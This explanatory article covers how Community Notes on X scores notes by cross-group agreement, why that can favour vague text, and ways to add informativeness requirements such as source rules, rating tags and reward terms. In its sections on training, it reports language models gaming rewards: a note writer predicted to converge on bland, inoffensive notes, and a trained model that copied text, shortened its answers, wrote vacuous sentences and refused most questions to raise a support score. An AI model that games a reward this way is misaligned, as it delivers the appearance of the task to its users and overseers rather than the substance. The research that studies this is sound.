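# Combining cross-group agreement rewards with informativeness requirements

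## How cross-group agreement is scored and why it can favour vague text

A cross-group agreement reward is a score that is high only when people who usually disagree with each other approve of the same text. Platforms use such scores to decide which reader-written corrections to display, and researchers have proposed training language models on them. A text that both sides accept is unlikely to be partisan, but a text can also win acceptance from both sides because it contains very little information. Designers can guard against this with an informativeness requirement, which is any added rule, rating or reward term that encourages specific and relevant content.

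The best-documented case is Community Notes on the social network X. It is a note system, which lets users write and rate short notes that add context to posts. The company started it in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Enrolled contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Raters can also tick rating tags, which are ready-made reasons such as good sources or missing key points. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that about 9% of notes reach this point, called Helpful status. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly requires people who disagreed in past ratings to agree that a note is helpful. Most of the research concerns X because X publishes its code and ratings.

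### The scoring model

The ratings form a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and nearly all of its cells are empty. A filled cell holds 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. X scores notes by matrix factorization, a technique that gives every rater and every note a few numbers and looks for the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predicted the rating that rater u gives note n as

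r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The terms are these:

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this particular rater.
- f_u · f_n is the part that viewpoint explains. Each rater has a viewpoint number f_u and each note has a matching number f_n. If the two have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up, and if the signs differ it goes down. Nobody labels the raters as left or right. The axis comes out of the rating patterns, and on X it happens to follow political leaning fairly closely.
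- i_n is the note intercept, the approval left over once leniency and viewpoint have explained what they can. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

A small example shows why a note needs approval from both sides to get a high intercept. Suppose half the raters have f_u = +1, half have f_u = −1, and everyone's baseline (μ + i_u) is 0.5. If every rater on the plus side gives a note 1 and every rater on the minus side gives it 0, setting f_n = 0.5 reproduces the ratings exactly, so the intercept stays at 0. If everyone gives a second note 1, only an intercept of 0.5 fits, because the viewpoint term moves the two sides' predicted ratings in opposite directions. If ninety of the first note's hundred raters came from the plus side, its raw approval would be 90%, enough to pass most majority votes, but its intercept would still be 0.

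The real fit also carries a penalty on large numbers. Wojcik and colleagues minimised

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

with λ_i = 0.15 and λ_f = 0.03. An intercept therefore costs five times as much as a viewpoint number of the same size, and the fit explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can before it credits the note. The team chose this because it cared more about keeping bad notes off the site than about catching every good one. A note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be rated helpful, and −0.08 or lower marked it as not helpful. After a first pass the program dropped raters whose early ratings had too often missed the provisional outcome, along with the ratings of contributors whose own notes had done badly, and fitted the model again. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

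The core of this is still in place. Laprevotte describes a bar of 0.40 on the intercept, a limit of 0.5 on the size of the note's viewpoint number, and several further checks. He also works out what the penalty does to notes with few ratings. If k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after subtracting baseline and viewpoint, then

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

A note with 10 ratings needs an r̄ of about 0.76 to pass, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. Passing therefore depends partly on the number of ratings, though since late 2025 X has also run the Gaussian scorer, an additional model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The penalty also means that one more favourable rating from somebody who shares the note's viewpoint can even lower the note's intercept, because the fit attributes the support to viewpoint.

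### Why the score can favour vague notes

The equation has no term for the note's wording, so content affects the score only through the ratings. Suppose a writer adds a detail that raises average approval by *a* in one group and lowers it by *b* in the other. If the groups are equal in size and have opposite viewpoint numbers, then ignoring the penalties, the intercept changes by (*a* − *b*)/2. A detail that annoys one side more than it pleases the other therefore lowers the note's score, however useful it is to readers.

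How often agreement scoring favours vague notes depends on the raters. They are asked whether a note is helpful, rather than whether they like its conclusion, and many people would call an empty note unhelpful. If raters on both sides rate vague notes low enough, the agreement score already acts as a kind of informativeness requirement.

Early evidence from Twitter gives no sign that scoring by cross-group agreement picks less informative notes than a majority vote does. Wojcik and colleagues showed users annotated posts, with or without the note, and asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In a December 2021 wave with 38 notes, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization, the cross-group method, were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post. The figure was 22% for notes chosen by a plain supermajority (at least 84% of ratings helpful). The 41% is probably too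 high, because the team used that wave to pick its algorithm, and a fresh wave in April 2022 with 46 notes gave 26%. This is a weaker test than letting a writer adjust to the score, because volunteers wrote the notes and the algorithm only chose among them.

This worry predates the idea of training note writers. In *Bridging Systems*, a paper on ranking systems that reward understanding across divides, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) noted that rewarding approval from diverse groups might encourage shallow content such as cat memes. A platform that promoted puppy videos would record more cross-group approval without improving its political discussion. They left open which additional signals might reward depth. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists the rise of generic content with broad appeal but little substance among the risks when such systems rely on language models.

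Scoring by agreement may also affect which posts get a note. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of crowd participation across languages, points out that these algorithms may favour subjects people can agree on and neglect contentious but checkable claims. This could happen even if every published note were perfectly specific.

### Training a writer on the score

In 2025 a group of academics and members of X's Community Notes team proposed going further than selection. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, called the method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. It adapts a standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. The comparisons usually come from a small group of paid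 labellers. The proposal replaces them with the ratings of the whole Community Notes population, in three steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how various types of users would rate a given note.
2. For each new draft, combine the predicted ratings into the note intercept that the draft could expect to receive.
3. Use that expected intercept as the reward when fine-tuning the language model that writes the notes.

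People would continue to rate whatever the model submitted, and those ratings alone would decide what X displays.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues warned that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would quickly find a "safe, bland optimum". Elsewhere they describe the danger as a single "optimally inoffensive" style that crowds out more expressive human notes. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Training is likely to be riskier here than selection because a volunteer writes only a handful of notes, mostly to correct something, while a model in training produces thousands of drafts. Training reinforces whatever reliably raises the score, including leaving out the sentence that half the raters will dislike. The reward is also only a prediction, and if the reward model's human-written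 examples include few deliberately empty notes, it may well overrate them.

They suggest also rewarding novelty. The system could give credit to notes that are stylistically new or that vary their framing or research, with human-written notes as examples to learn from. The paper is a proposal and contains no formula for this and no experiment. The remedy also seems better suited to preventing similar notes than empty ones, because a note can be original and still say little. Credit for new lines of research addresses emptiness more directly, because research can turn up facts.

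It appears that nobody has yet measured a drift toward blandness in published notes, so it remains a prediction. X now runs a note writer built partly on community ratings, and Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it writes 52% of the notes that reach Helpful status. Their results cover statuses, ratings, views and speed, none of which would show whether notes are becoming vaguer.

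The nearest evidence comes from an off-the-shelf model that worked from written instructions and was not trained on the agreement score. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used it in a system that wrote notes on X for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Among raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 69.0% on average ticked that the AI note addressed the claim, against 68.3% for human notes. Among those with reservations, 38.4% ticked that the AI note missed key points, against 39.0% for human notes. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring about AI-written notes in general, but it does not show the effect of training on the agreement score. A proper test would compare one writer's notes before and after such training, measuring how many checkable claims they contain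 and how similar they are to each other.

### What counts as informative

Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that a broad range of people find helpful and that are "objectively informative", meaning that they improve readers' understanding of a post's core claims. Testing for this effect requires an experiment. A workable definition for judging a text directly is that it is informative to the extent that it makes specific, checkable statements relevant to the claim at issue. A related measure is claim density, the number of separate checkable claims in a text relative to its length or to a baseline answer. It measures specificity but not relevance.

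Informativeness is distinct from accuracy, length and confidence. Suppose a post says that violent crime in a city has doubled under its mayor. The reply "crime statistics can be complicated" is accurate but uninformative. A reply that "recorded violent crime rose by 10%" is informative, but wrong if the true figure is 15%. Accuracy therefore still needs its own check, and a badly designed informativeness requirement could make accuracy worse by encouraging writers to guess at details they do not know.

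Neither length nor confidence is a reliable sign that a note is informative. In the study by Li and Bakker, AI notes averaged 35.8 words and human notes 26.9, but raters complained about missing key points at the same rate for both. A hedged claim such as "the rise was probably between 5% and 15%" contains far more information than a decisive one such as "this post is completely false".

Measured informativeness also depends on the question asked, and asking for a general impression can miss what readers learned from a note. Wojcik and colleagues found that notes seemed to have no substantial effect when they asked people whether a post was accurate, but a large effect when they asked about the post's specific claim. The two answers correlated only modestly (0.45) among people who saw no note, and less (0.29) among people who did. The team guesses that many readers conceded the factual point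 but still called the post accurate because it spoke to some larger truth.

### Four ways to add the requirement

No platform can run a survey experiment on every note, so designers use a stand-in for informativeness, such as a link, a rating tag or a count of claims. They can combine it with the agreement score in four ways.

A *gate* is a condition a text must meet before its agreement score counts. For example, a gate might exclude notes without a link. Gates are easy to apply and predictable, but selection among the notes that pass depends only on agreement. A writer trained under a gate therefore has an incentive to do only the minimum needed to pass.

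Designers can instead set a *higher approval threshold* for doubtful notes, requiring an intercept of, for example, 0.55 where others need 0.40. An exceptionally well-liked note can still pass, which is useful when the stand-in is unreliable.

A *veto* removes a note when raters or a program find a particular fault in it. Its logic resembles a gate's, except that when there is no evidence either way, a gate keeps the note out and a veto lets it in. Laprevotte's proposed rule for publishing more notes includes a veto, though not for informativeness. This veto blocks a candidate note if an earlier note with rating evidence at least as strong in every respect ended up as not helpful.

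The last option is an *added reward term*, where the system maximises the note intercept plus a weight times the informativeness measure. This suits training because extra informativeness always raises the reward. It also lets a high enough value on one term make up for a low value on the other, which the other three methods do not permit in the same way.

In an invented example, three notes compete under the post about violent crime. The mayor's supporters (f_u = +1) and opponents (f_u = −1) rate them in equal numbers, every rater has a baseline of 0.30, and there are enough ratings to make the penalties negligible. Each note's intercept is then the average of the two groups' mean ratings, minus 0.30.

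| | Vague note | Specific note | Padded note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Crime figures depend on how they are counted. Look at several sources. | Police recorded 4,200 violent crimes in the year before the mayor took office and 4,620 last year. | The city has 410,000 residents and six police districts. The mayor took office in 2022. Police publish crime figures every March. |
| Link | None | Police figures | City home page |
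| Mean rating, supporters | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mean rating, opponents | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Note intercept | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| "Missing key points", supporters | 4 in 10 | 0 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| "Missing key points", opponents | 4 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Checkable claims | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Checkable claims about the rise in crime | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three clear the usual bar of 0.40. Suppose the platform shows whichever eligible note has the highest score.

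| Rule | Vague | Specific | Padded | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.475 | Vague |
| Gate: the note must contain a link | out | 0.450 | 0.475 | Padded |
| Higher threshold: 0.55 if at least 35% of all raters tick "missing key points" | out | 0.450 | 0.475 | Padded |
| Veto: out if at least 30% of each group tick "missing key points" | out | 0.450 | out | Specific |
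| Reward term: 0.05 for each checkable claim | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.675 | Padded |
| Reward term: 0.05 for each checkable claim about the rise in crime | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.475 | Specific |

Every rule except the claim count limited to the rise in crime depends either on something a padded note can supply or on a chosen cut-off. The link gate fails because it accepts any link. If it required a source for the disputed figure, only the specific note would pass. The higher threshold fails narrowly because 30% of raters complained about the padded note and the cut-off was 35%. With a cut-off of 30%, the padded note would have had to reach 0.55, and the specific note would have won. The veto's success here is therefore not due to its being a veto, since the higher threshold could have picked the same winner.

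The requirement removes a note only when both groups complain, which is worth copying. If either group could remove a note alone, three opponents in ten could remove the specific note by ticking "missing key points" because they disliked it, and the requirement would harm the notes it was meant to protect. Stricter settings can also leave more posts without a note, because a post whose notes all fail gets none.

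With the reward term, the ranking depends on the weight given to each relevant claim. The specific note trails the vague one by 0.05 and has two relevant claims, so it wins only if each claim adds more than 0.025. At 0.02 per claim, the vague note leads, 0.500 to 0.490. Too large a weight can favour one-sided notes. At 0.05 per claim, a one-sided note with an intercept of only 0.10 and ten relevant claims scores 0.60, higher than any other note in the example, although one of the groups may have rejected it outright. Keeping the minimum intercept of 0.40 alongside the reward term would rule that note out.

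## Requiring sources

The simplest informativeness requirement is a link to a source. X made these links, previously optional, compulsory for proposed notes on 17 October 2023. Contributors cannot submit a note without one, so the requirement applies before any rating takes place.

X said notes with sources were much more likely to reach Helpful status because raters and readers could verify them more easily, according to the announcement quoted in Engadget's *X now requires community fact checks to include sources* (2023). X had not required sources earlier because some helpful notes need no source, such as those that point to a detail in the post's own picture. It considered these cases uncommon and expected the change to do good overall. Social Media Today also quotes an exemption for notes explaining why a post needs no added context. A contributor who thinks a post is accurate, or an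 obvious joke, may have nothing to link to.

X did not say what counts as a source, and Engadget found no guidelines on it. Elon Musk, who owns X, told contributors to avoid press articles from outlets he regarded as propaganda, but Social Media Today could not tell what would happen to a note that cited one. In practice, a note only needs to include a link, and raters judge the link's quality. Automated note writers must also include a source URL in the text of every note.

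Meta's wording is stricter. *Community Notes* limits each note to 500 characters and requires a link to a source that supports it. However, Meta describes no separate check that the source does support the note. It leaves that judgment to raters and removes only notes that break its general content standards.

TikTok opened its own note system, Footnotes, to American users in July 2025. In *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*, Presser (2025) reported nearly 80,000 eligible contributors and described a system that looks for agreement between people with different opinions. According to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, a footnote must include a source, either an outside website or another TikTok video. Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to* likewise describes a footnote as a short comment with a link. Its reviewer read 100 proposed footnotes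 and doubted the feature would be a great success.

On X, too, note writers often cite the platform itself. Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024), in *Who Checks the Checkers?*, examined the sources in 544,995 notes and found that writers cited Twitter more than any other site, 60,168 times, with Wikipedia second. A post can be a good source, since an old one can be the best proof that a supposedly new photograph is years old.

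How well a source requirement works also depends on what sources are available. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, noted that contributors would ideally support their notes with independent media. Where the press is not free, requiring sources could keep out accurate notes or push contributors toward official outlets.

### Do notes with sources get better ratings?

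Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*. They analyzed the 41,128 notes written on X between October 2022 and June 2023 that had at least one vote, with 2,848,825 ratings in total. They used a regression to compare the share of raters who answered yes when asked whether a note was helpful, for notes with and without an external link. The regression controlled for the note's length, reading difficulty and sentiment, along with features of the post such as its age, its author's follower count and whether it was political.

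The odds of a helpful vote, meaning the ratio of helpful votes to all other votes, were 2.70 times as high for notes with a link. The change in percentage depends on the starting point. If a note without a link gets 50% helpful votes, its odds are 1, and raising them to 2.70 brings the share to about 73%. Including a link had by far the largest effect in the model, and additional links were associated with slightly better ratings.

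The kind of source mattered less than having one. Solovev and Pröllochs took political bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which left them with 21,307 notes whose sources it had rated. A note that linked to a highly biased site was about 7% less likely to get a helpful vote than one that linked to a site with low bias. Biased sources lowered ratings whether they leaned left or right, and somewhat more if they leaned left. The results by type of source were as follows, where a figure above 1 means better odds of a helpful vote:

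| Type of source | Share of all links | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 3.34% | 1.41 |
| Social media posts | 13.97% | 1.39 |
| Public authorities | 18.25% | 1.20 |
| Media outlets | 50.09% | 1.17 |
| Encyclopedias | 5.82% | 0.98 |
| Scientific literature | 7.04% | 0.88 |

Scientific papers ranked last for helpful votes, although they are often the best evidence available. Raters may find them hard to read, or writers may cite them mostly on disputed subjects. Either way, helpful votes are an imperfect measure of a source's strength.

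Kangur and colleagues found a different pattern for bias. Notes citing left-leaning or right-leaning sources ended up helpful relatively more often than notes citing centrist ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kangur and colleagues grouped mildly left-leaning mainstream outlets with strongly partisan ones and compared final statuses without adjusting for the subject of the post. They did find that notes citing outlets with a poor factual record fared worse.

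### Why this does not show what the mandate achieved

All the notes that Solovev and Pröllochs studied predate the mandate, so their writers chose whether to add a link. Those who added one probably take more care in general and know more about the subject. Solovev and Pröllochs suggest that a link may reflect the writer's effort and expertise. The posts differ too, since a false quotation is easier to refute with a source than a misleading insinuation. Requiring a link doesn't make a careless writer more careful or a post easier to refute. X's observation that sourced notes reach Helpful status more often has the same problem.

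There was also little room for improvement, because 88.66% of the notes already had a link. If notes without a link received 50% helpful votes and notes with one received 73%, the overall average would be about 70%. Even if links caused the entire difference, adding one to every remaining note would raise the average by less than three percentage points. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since some of those notes concerned details visible in the post and needed no source.

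Helpful votes also don't measure cross-group agreement. If most raters share a viewpoint, citing a partisan source they like can raise a note's share of helpful votes without raising the note intercept.

A before-and-after comparison would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one for the source mandate. Kangur and colleagues use data from January 2021 to January 2024, which include the change, but they analyse the whole period together. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) applies a suitable design to another rule, treating the introduction of Rating Impact in September 2022 as a natural break in the data. Rating Impact is a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's eventual status, and contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

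The same approach could work for the source rule. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) reports that the share of notes X displayed stayed at around 0.1 after April 2023, which gives a fairly steady baseline. But X began requiring sources days into the Israel-Hamas war, when posts about the war were flooding the site. X also reported that thousands of new contributors had just joined. Any change in the notes that month could have come from the war or the newcomers.

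Notes arguing that a post needs no context were exempt from the rule but went through the same upheaval, so a study could partly solve this problem by comparing how exempt and non-exempt notes changed. It would also need to count how many notes people wrote, because if the mandate merely discouraged writers of weak notes, the share reaching Helpful status would rise even if no note improved. Testing informativeness directly would require comparing claim density too.

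### What a link guarantees

A link lets raters and readers check a claim. This is especially useful to raters who distrust the writer, because they can judge the source instead. But a link does not ensure that the note says anything specific or that the source agrees with it.

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, give examples of nearly empty notes with good links. Among the 664,000 English-language notes on X that they studied, 7% of helpful notes linked to professional fact-checkers, compared with 1% of unhelpful ones. One note with such a link says only "This claim ruled mostly false" and links to an article by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Another consists of the word "unfounded" and a link to Snopes, a similar site. The links lead to full analyses, but someone who reads only the note learns the verdict without learning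 which claim was wrong or why. Both notes would meet X's source requirement, though some raters marked their sources as missing or unreliable.

In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined whether the sources cited in health notes on X support those notes. They took 634 notes with Helpful status and 634 rated not helpful, all with links. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each source was relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note represented it correctly.

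| | Source relevant | Source relevant and correctly represented |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful notes | 89.27% | 75.24% |
| Not helpful notes | 71.45% | 44.32% |

Sources held up far more often in the helpful notes, so the ratings clearly do some filtering. Still, about a quarter of the notes that had both a link and cross-group approval failed one of the two tests. For example, one post said the American Heart Association had warned that COVID-19 vaccines had given 90% of vaccinated people an irreversible heart condition. The note on that post linked to an Association page about preventing heart disease, which did not mention the vaccines. The claim may well have been false, but the linked page gave no evidence of that.

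In 89 of the helpful notes, the source was relevant but GPT-4.1 judged that the note misrepresented it. Two human experts reviewed these notes and found unsupported claims, misreadings, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Wu and colleagues suspect that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This is plausible, but they did not measure fluency, and the result would be the same if raters never opened the link. The exact percentages also depend on GPT-4.1's judgement.

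Evidence can be measured more finely than by checking whether a note has a link. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of notes on the Chinese network Weibo, grades their evidence from 1 to 5. A bare assertion gets 1, and a note gets 5 if specific support clearly connects the evidence to the conclusion. Under the grading instructions, "A link marker alone is not evidence", but a clearly identified source should not automatically get the lowest mark just because it is inaccessible. The researchers use this scale to study notes, but a platform could add it as a term in its reward. "This claim ruled mostly false" would then earn less than a note that explained the error, even if both cited the same article.

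### Training models to cite evidence

Language model developers have tried to reward the use of sources directly. Two early examples, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), learned from people's judgements of answers with supporting quotations. Newer systems mostly use another model to judge the answers.

Rewarding correct answers is not enough to produce good citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examines search agents trained to reach correct final answers. It measures how often an agent attaches a citation to a sentence that came from somewhere else, and compares this rate with that of the model before training. For the agent Search-R1, the change ranged from −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points across four sets of questions, and every confidence interval included zero. This makes sense because the reward depended on the answer and not on the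 citations, so wrong citations did not lower it.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained *DR Tulu*, a fairly small model that searches the web and writes long answers with references, by rewarding both content and citations. The main reward came from rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A judge model scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward was the weighted total. A further term rewarded citations that supported the relevant claims. During training, another model added rubric items based on what the answers were getting right and wrong. Some of these penalised bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.

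This training raised the average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. On a test about scientific literature that grades both content and citations, the score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The citation term may not have contributed much to these gains. When Shao and colleagues split one training run into a version with the term and a version without it, overall performance was similar. They had also switched the term off after 650 steps of the main run, because it no longer seemed to help and slowed training considerably. But they switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000, because citation performance had dropped. Rewarding content does not seem to have kept citations accurate indefinitely, and such a decline may not show up in overall scores.

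The opposite problem, good support with little content, is closer to the one that agreement rewards face. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker, a model trained to compare claims with sources, found the passages to support. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. If ρ is the share of sentences the model copies, s_c the share of copied sentences that pass and s_a the share of its own sentences that pass, the reward is

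R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Because s_c is larger than s_a, the model can raise its reward by copying more, without becoming more reliable in what it writes itself. It can also write less, or write sentences so empty that they need no evidence. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

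All of these results come from training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B model. In the table, "expected answers found" is the percentage of the short answers on a reference list that appear in the model's text, a rough measure of completeness.

| Training | Reward | Text copied (%) | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
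| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

With the plain support reward, the model's answers were almost perfectly supported, but they were only about 14 words long and left out much of what the question called for. When copying was penalised, the model refused most questions, and two thirds of its sentences were vacuous. The model was hacking the reward in both cases, and each penalty mainly changed how it did so.

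Their remedy gives credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns nothing if the model copied it, if it is vacuous, or if the checker puts the probability that the passages support it at one half or less. Otherwise, with p as that probability, its credit is

1 − ln p / ln ½

A sentence with p = 0.75 gets a credit of about 0.58, and one with p = 1 gets 1. Training then compares each sentence with all the others from the model's several attempts at the same question, and reinforces those with above-average credit. The standard method instead gives the whole answer one score, so an empty sentence gets credit for the good ones around it.

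Across four models and five sets of questions, training reduced the unsupported share of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Completeness improved much less. On average, the answers covered 46.8% of the reference answer, up from 45.0% before training, whereas the plain support reward with a drift penalty reduced coverage to 42.0%. In a blind check of one model's answers, people found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. One drawback is that the trained models refuse less often even when the passages do not contain the answer.

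For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1% when Pham and colleagues removed the test for them. A note system could adapt this test by asking whether a sentence already follows from the post. This would catch notes that merely repeat the post, but it would miss many bland ones. For example, "Crime figures depend on how they are counted" does not follow from a claim that crime has doubled, and many sources would support it.

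A list of necessary facts would handle that sentence better. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a citation reward in which a judge model receives the correct answer and a list of the separate pieces of evidence behind it, then counts how many of them the citations cover. The judge does not count vague references, and it also checks for redundant and irrelevant citations. For a note system, somebody would have to draw up the list first, which is hard for a claim that appeared an hour ago.

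Depending on its details, such a reward can still have the weakness of a bare link requirement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights the quality of the support at 0.6 and the format of the citations at 0.4. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing still earns 0.4 on this part of the reward.

None of these training methods rewarded cross-group agreement. Their rewards came from checkers, rubrics and reference answers, so they show how a source requirement works in other settings. X, Meta and TikTok combine agreement with a source rule, but no published comparison isolates the rule's effect. For training a note writer, the results of Pham and colleagues suggest that simply adding a support reward to an agreement reward would be a mistake. A short, uncontroversial sentence that any source would confirm scores well on both.

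## Asking raters whether a note addresses the claim

A program can check that a note contains a link, but judging whether the note deals with the post takes a reader. On X, raters record this judgement with rating tags. Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, a study of automatic note writing, list five helpful tags and nine unhelpful ones. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Helpful tags | Unhelpful tags |
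|---|---|---|
| What the note covers | Directly addresses the post's claim; provides important context | Misses key points or irrelevant |
| Sources | Cites high-quality sources | Sources not included or unreliable; sources do not support note |
| Accuracy | None | Incorrect information; opinion or speculation |
| Wording and tone | Easy to understand; neutral or unbiased language | Typos or unclear language; argumentative or biased language; harassment or abuse |
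| Need for a note | None | Note not needed on this post |

Only the three tags in the top row concern what the note covers, and they are imprecise. "Misses key points or irrelevant" applies both to a vague note and to a precise note about the wrong subject, so a writer can't tell from a high count which fault to fix.

X used to have an "informative" tag, which is missing from the list above. It appears among the reasons in the data from *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), which collected 104,966 posts with rated notes from January 2021 to December 2024. According to 1Cademy's (2021) summary of a study of the first Birdwatch ratings, informativeness was the most common reason for finding a note helpful (31%), ahead of clarity (24%) and trustworthy sources (19%). Among reasons for finding a note unhelpful, missing key ideas (15%) came behind opinion or bias (25%) and unreliable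 sources (20%). X may not have lost much by dropping the tag, since raters could easily have ticked it as a general compliment.

### How tags change a note's status

X does not use tags to calculate the note intercept. It uses them in separate rules, which it publishes in a code repository that also supplies the text of its Community Notes Guide.

| Rule | Tags counted | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
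| Explanation tags | Any two that fit the note's status | Without two, the note goes back to needing more ratings |
| Tag outlier filter | Unhelpful tags, including missing key points | The note needs an intercept of 0.50 instead of 0.40 |
| "Incorrect" filter | Incorrect information | The note needs a higher intercept, or cannot become Helpful |
| Note Diligence | Faults of accuracy or sourcing | The note cannot become Helpful |
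| Confidence model | Shares of helpful and unhelpful tags | Helpful status comes up to 180 minutes later |

Xing and colleagues describe X's requirement for explanation tags, under which X looks for the top two tags that match a note's status and withdraws the status if it cannot find two. This apparently doesn't ensure that a helpful note has much content, because the tags "easy to understand" and "neutral or unbiased language" would be enough, and a nearly empty note can earn both.

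The tag outlier filter comes closest to penalising vagueness. It applies when an unhelpful tag is unusually common on a note that would otherwise pass. The filter gives more weight to tags from raters whose viewpoint numbers are close to the note's. This is sensible because people expected to like a note have less reason to invent faults in it.

The extra approval needed to reach 0.50 is larger for notes with fewer ratings. By Laprevotte's formula for the penalty on notes with few ratings, a note with 100 ratings needs an average approval, after subtracting baseline and viewpoint, of 0.54 instead of 0.44. A note with 20 ratings needs 0.72 instead of 0.58.

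The filter's higher bar can stop a specific but disputed note and let a vague one through, because a note that offends nobody can have a high intercept to begin with. In the invented crime example, the vague note scored 0.50, right at the higher bar, although four in ten raters on each side had ticked "missing key points". The specific note scored only 0.45, so it would have failed if enough raters had called it argumentative or biased to trigger the filter.

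The "Incorrect" filter uses a more selective test. According to X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), the program estimates how likely each rater is to mark a given note incorrect, based on properties such as the rater's viewpoint number. If the tag is "surprisingly popular" among raters who were unlikely to use it, the note must meet a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal blocks the note entirely. According to its changelog, X expanded this filtering on 20 October 2023, three days after it made links compulsory.

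Note Diligence followed some time after 13 November 2023. It is another matrix factorization that weights raters, but it detects agreement about a note's faults rather than its merits. If raters with different viewpoints agree that a note is inaccurate or badly sourced, the note cannot reach Helpful status, even if it scored well otherwise.

Neither rule addresses vagueness, since a vague note can be accurate and well sourced. The rules may even encourage vague notes, because raters could mark any figure in a note as incorrect or poorly sourced. X could run the same kind of model on "misses key points" to produce a vagueness score that counts only complaints shared by both sides, but there is no sign that it has done so.

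X has a rule like this for overall ratings. Since 28 February 2025, a note gets Not Helpful status if it has at least three raters on each side of the viewpoint axis, an average rating of 0.4 or less on each side, and a mean of 0.3 or less across the two averages. For example, averages of 0.35 and 0.25 would be low enough. The rule catches a vague note only if people on both sides already rate it badly, so it would not catch the vague crime note, which averages 0.80 on each side.

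The confidence model affects only timing. X trained it on notes that had at some point met the standard for Helpful status, to predict which would later lose it. Its inputs include the shares of each note's ratings that carry helpful and unhelpful tags and, since March 2025, the ratings of other notes on the same post. For instance, if raters have tagged several notes under a post "note not needed", they may be responding to the post rather than the notes, and a new note there will probably get the same tag. Every note waits at least 30 minutes, and one that seems likely to lose Helpful status can wait up to 180 minutes to collect more ratings. After that, the matrix factorization determines whether it appears, so a vague note that keeps its support is still shown.

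X also uses tags to train a classifier that helps to screen notes by AI writers.

### How well the tags capture content

All of these rules assume that raters mean the same thing by the same tag. Xing and colleagues point out that X has no official definitions of the tags. To study how raters used the tags, they ran X's ranking code on the public data, kept the notes whose final status was helpful or not helpful, and recorded the reasons the code assigned to each. The most common reasons for helpful notes were clarity, important context and addressing the claim. Missing key points was among the most common reasons for unhelpful notes.

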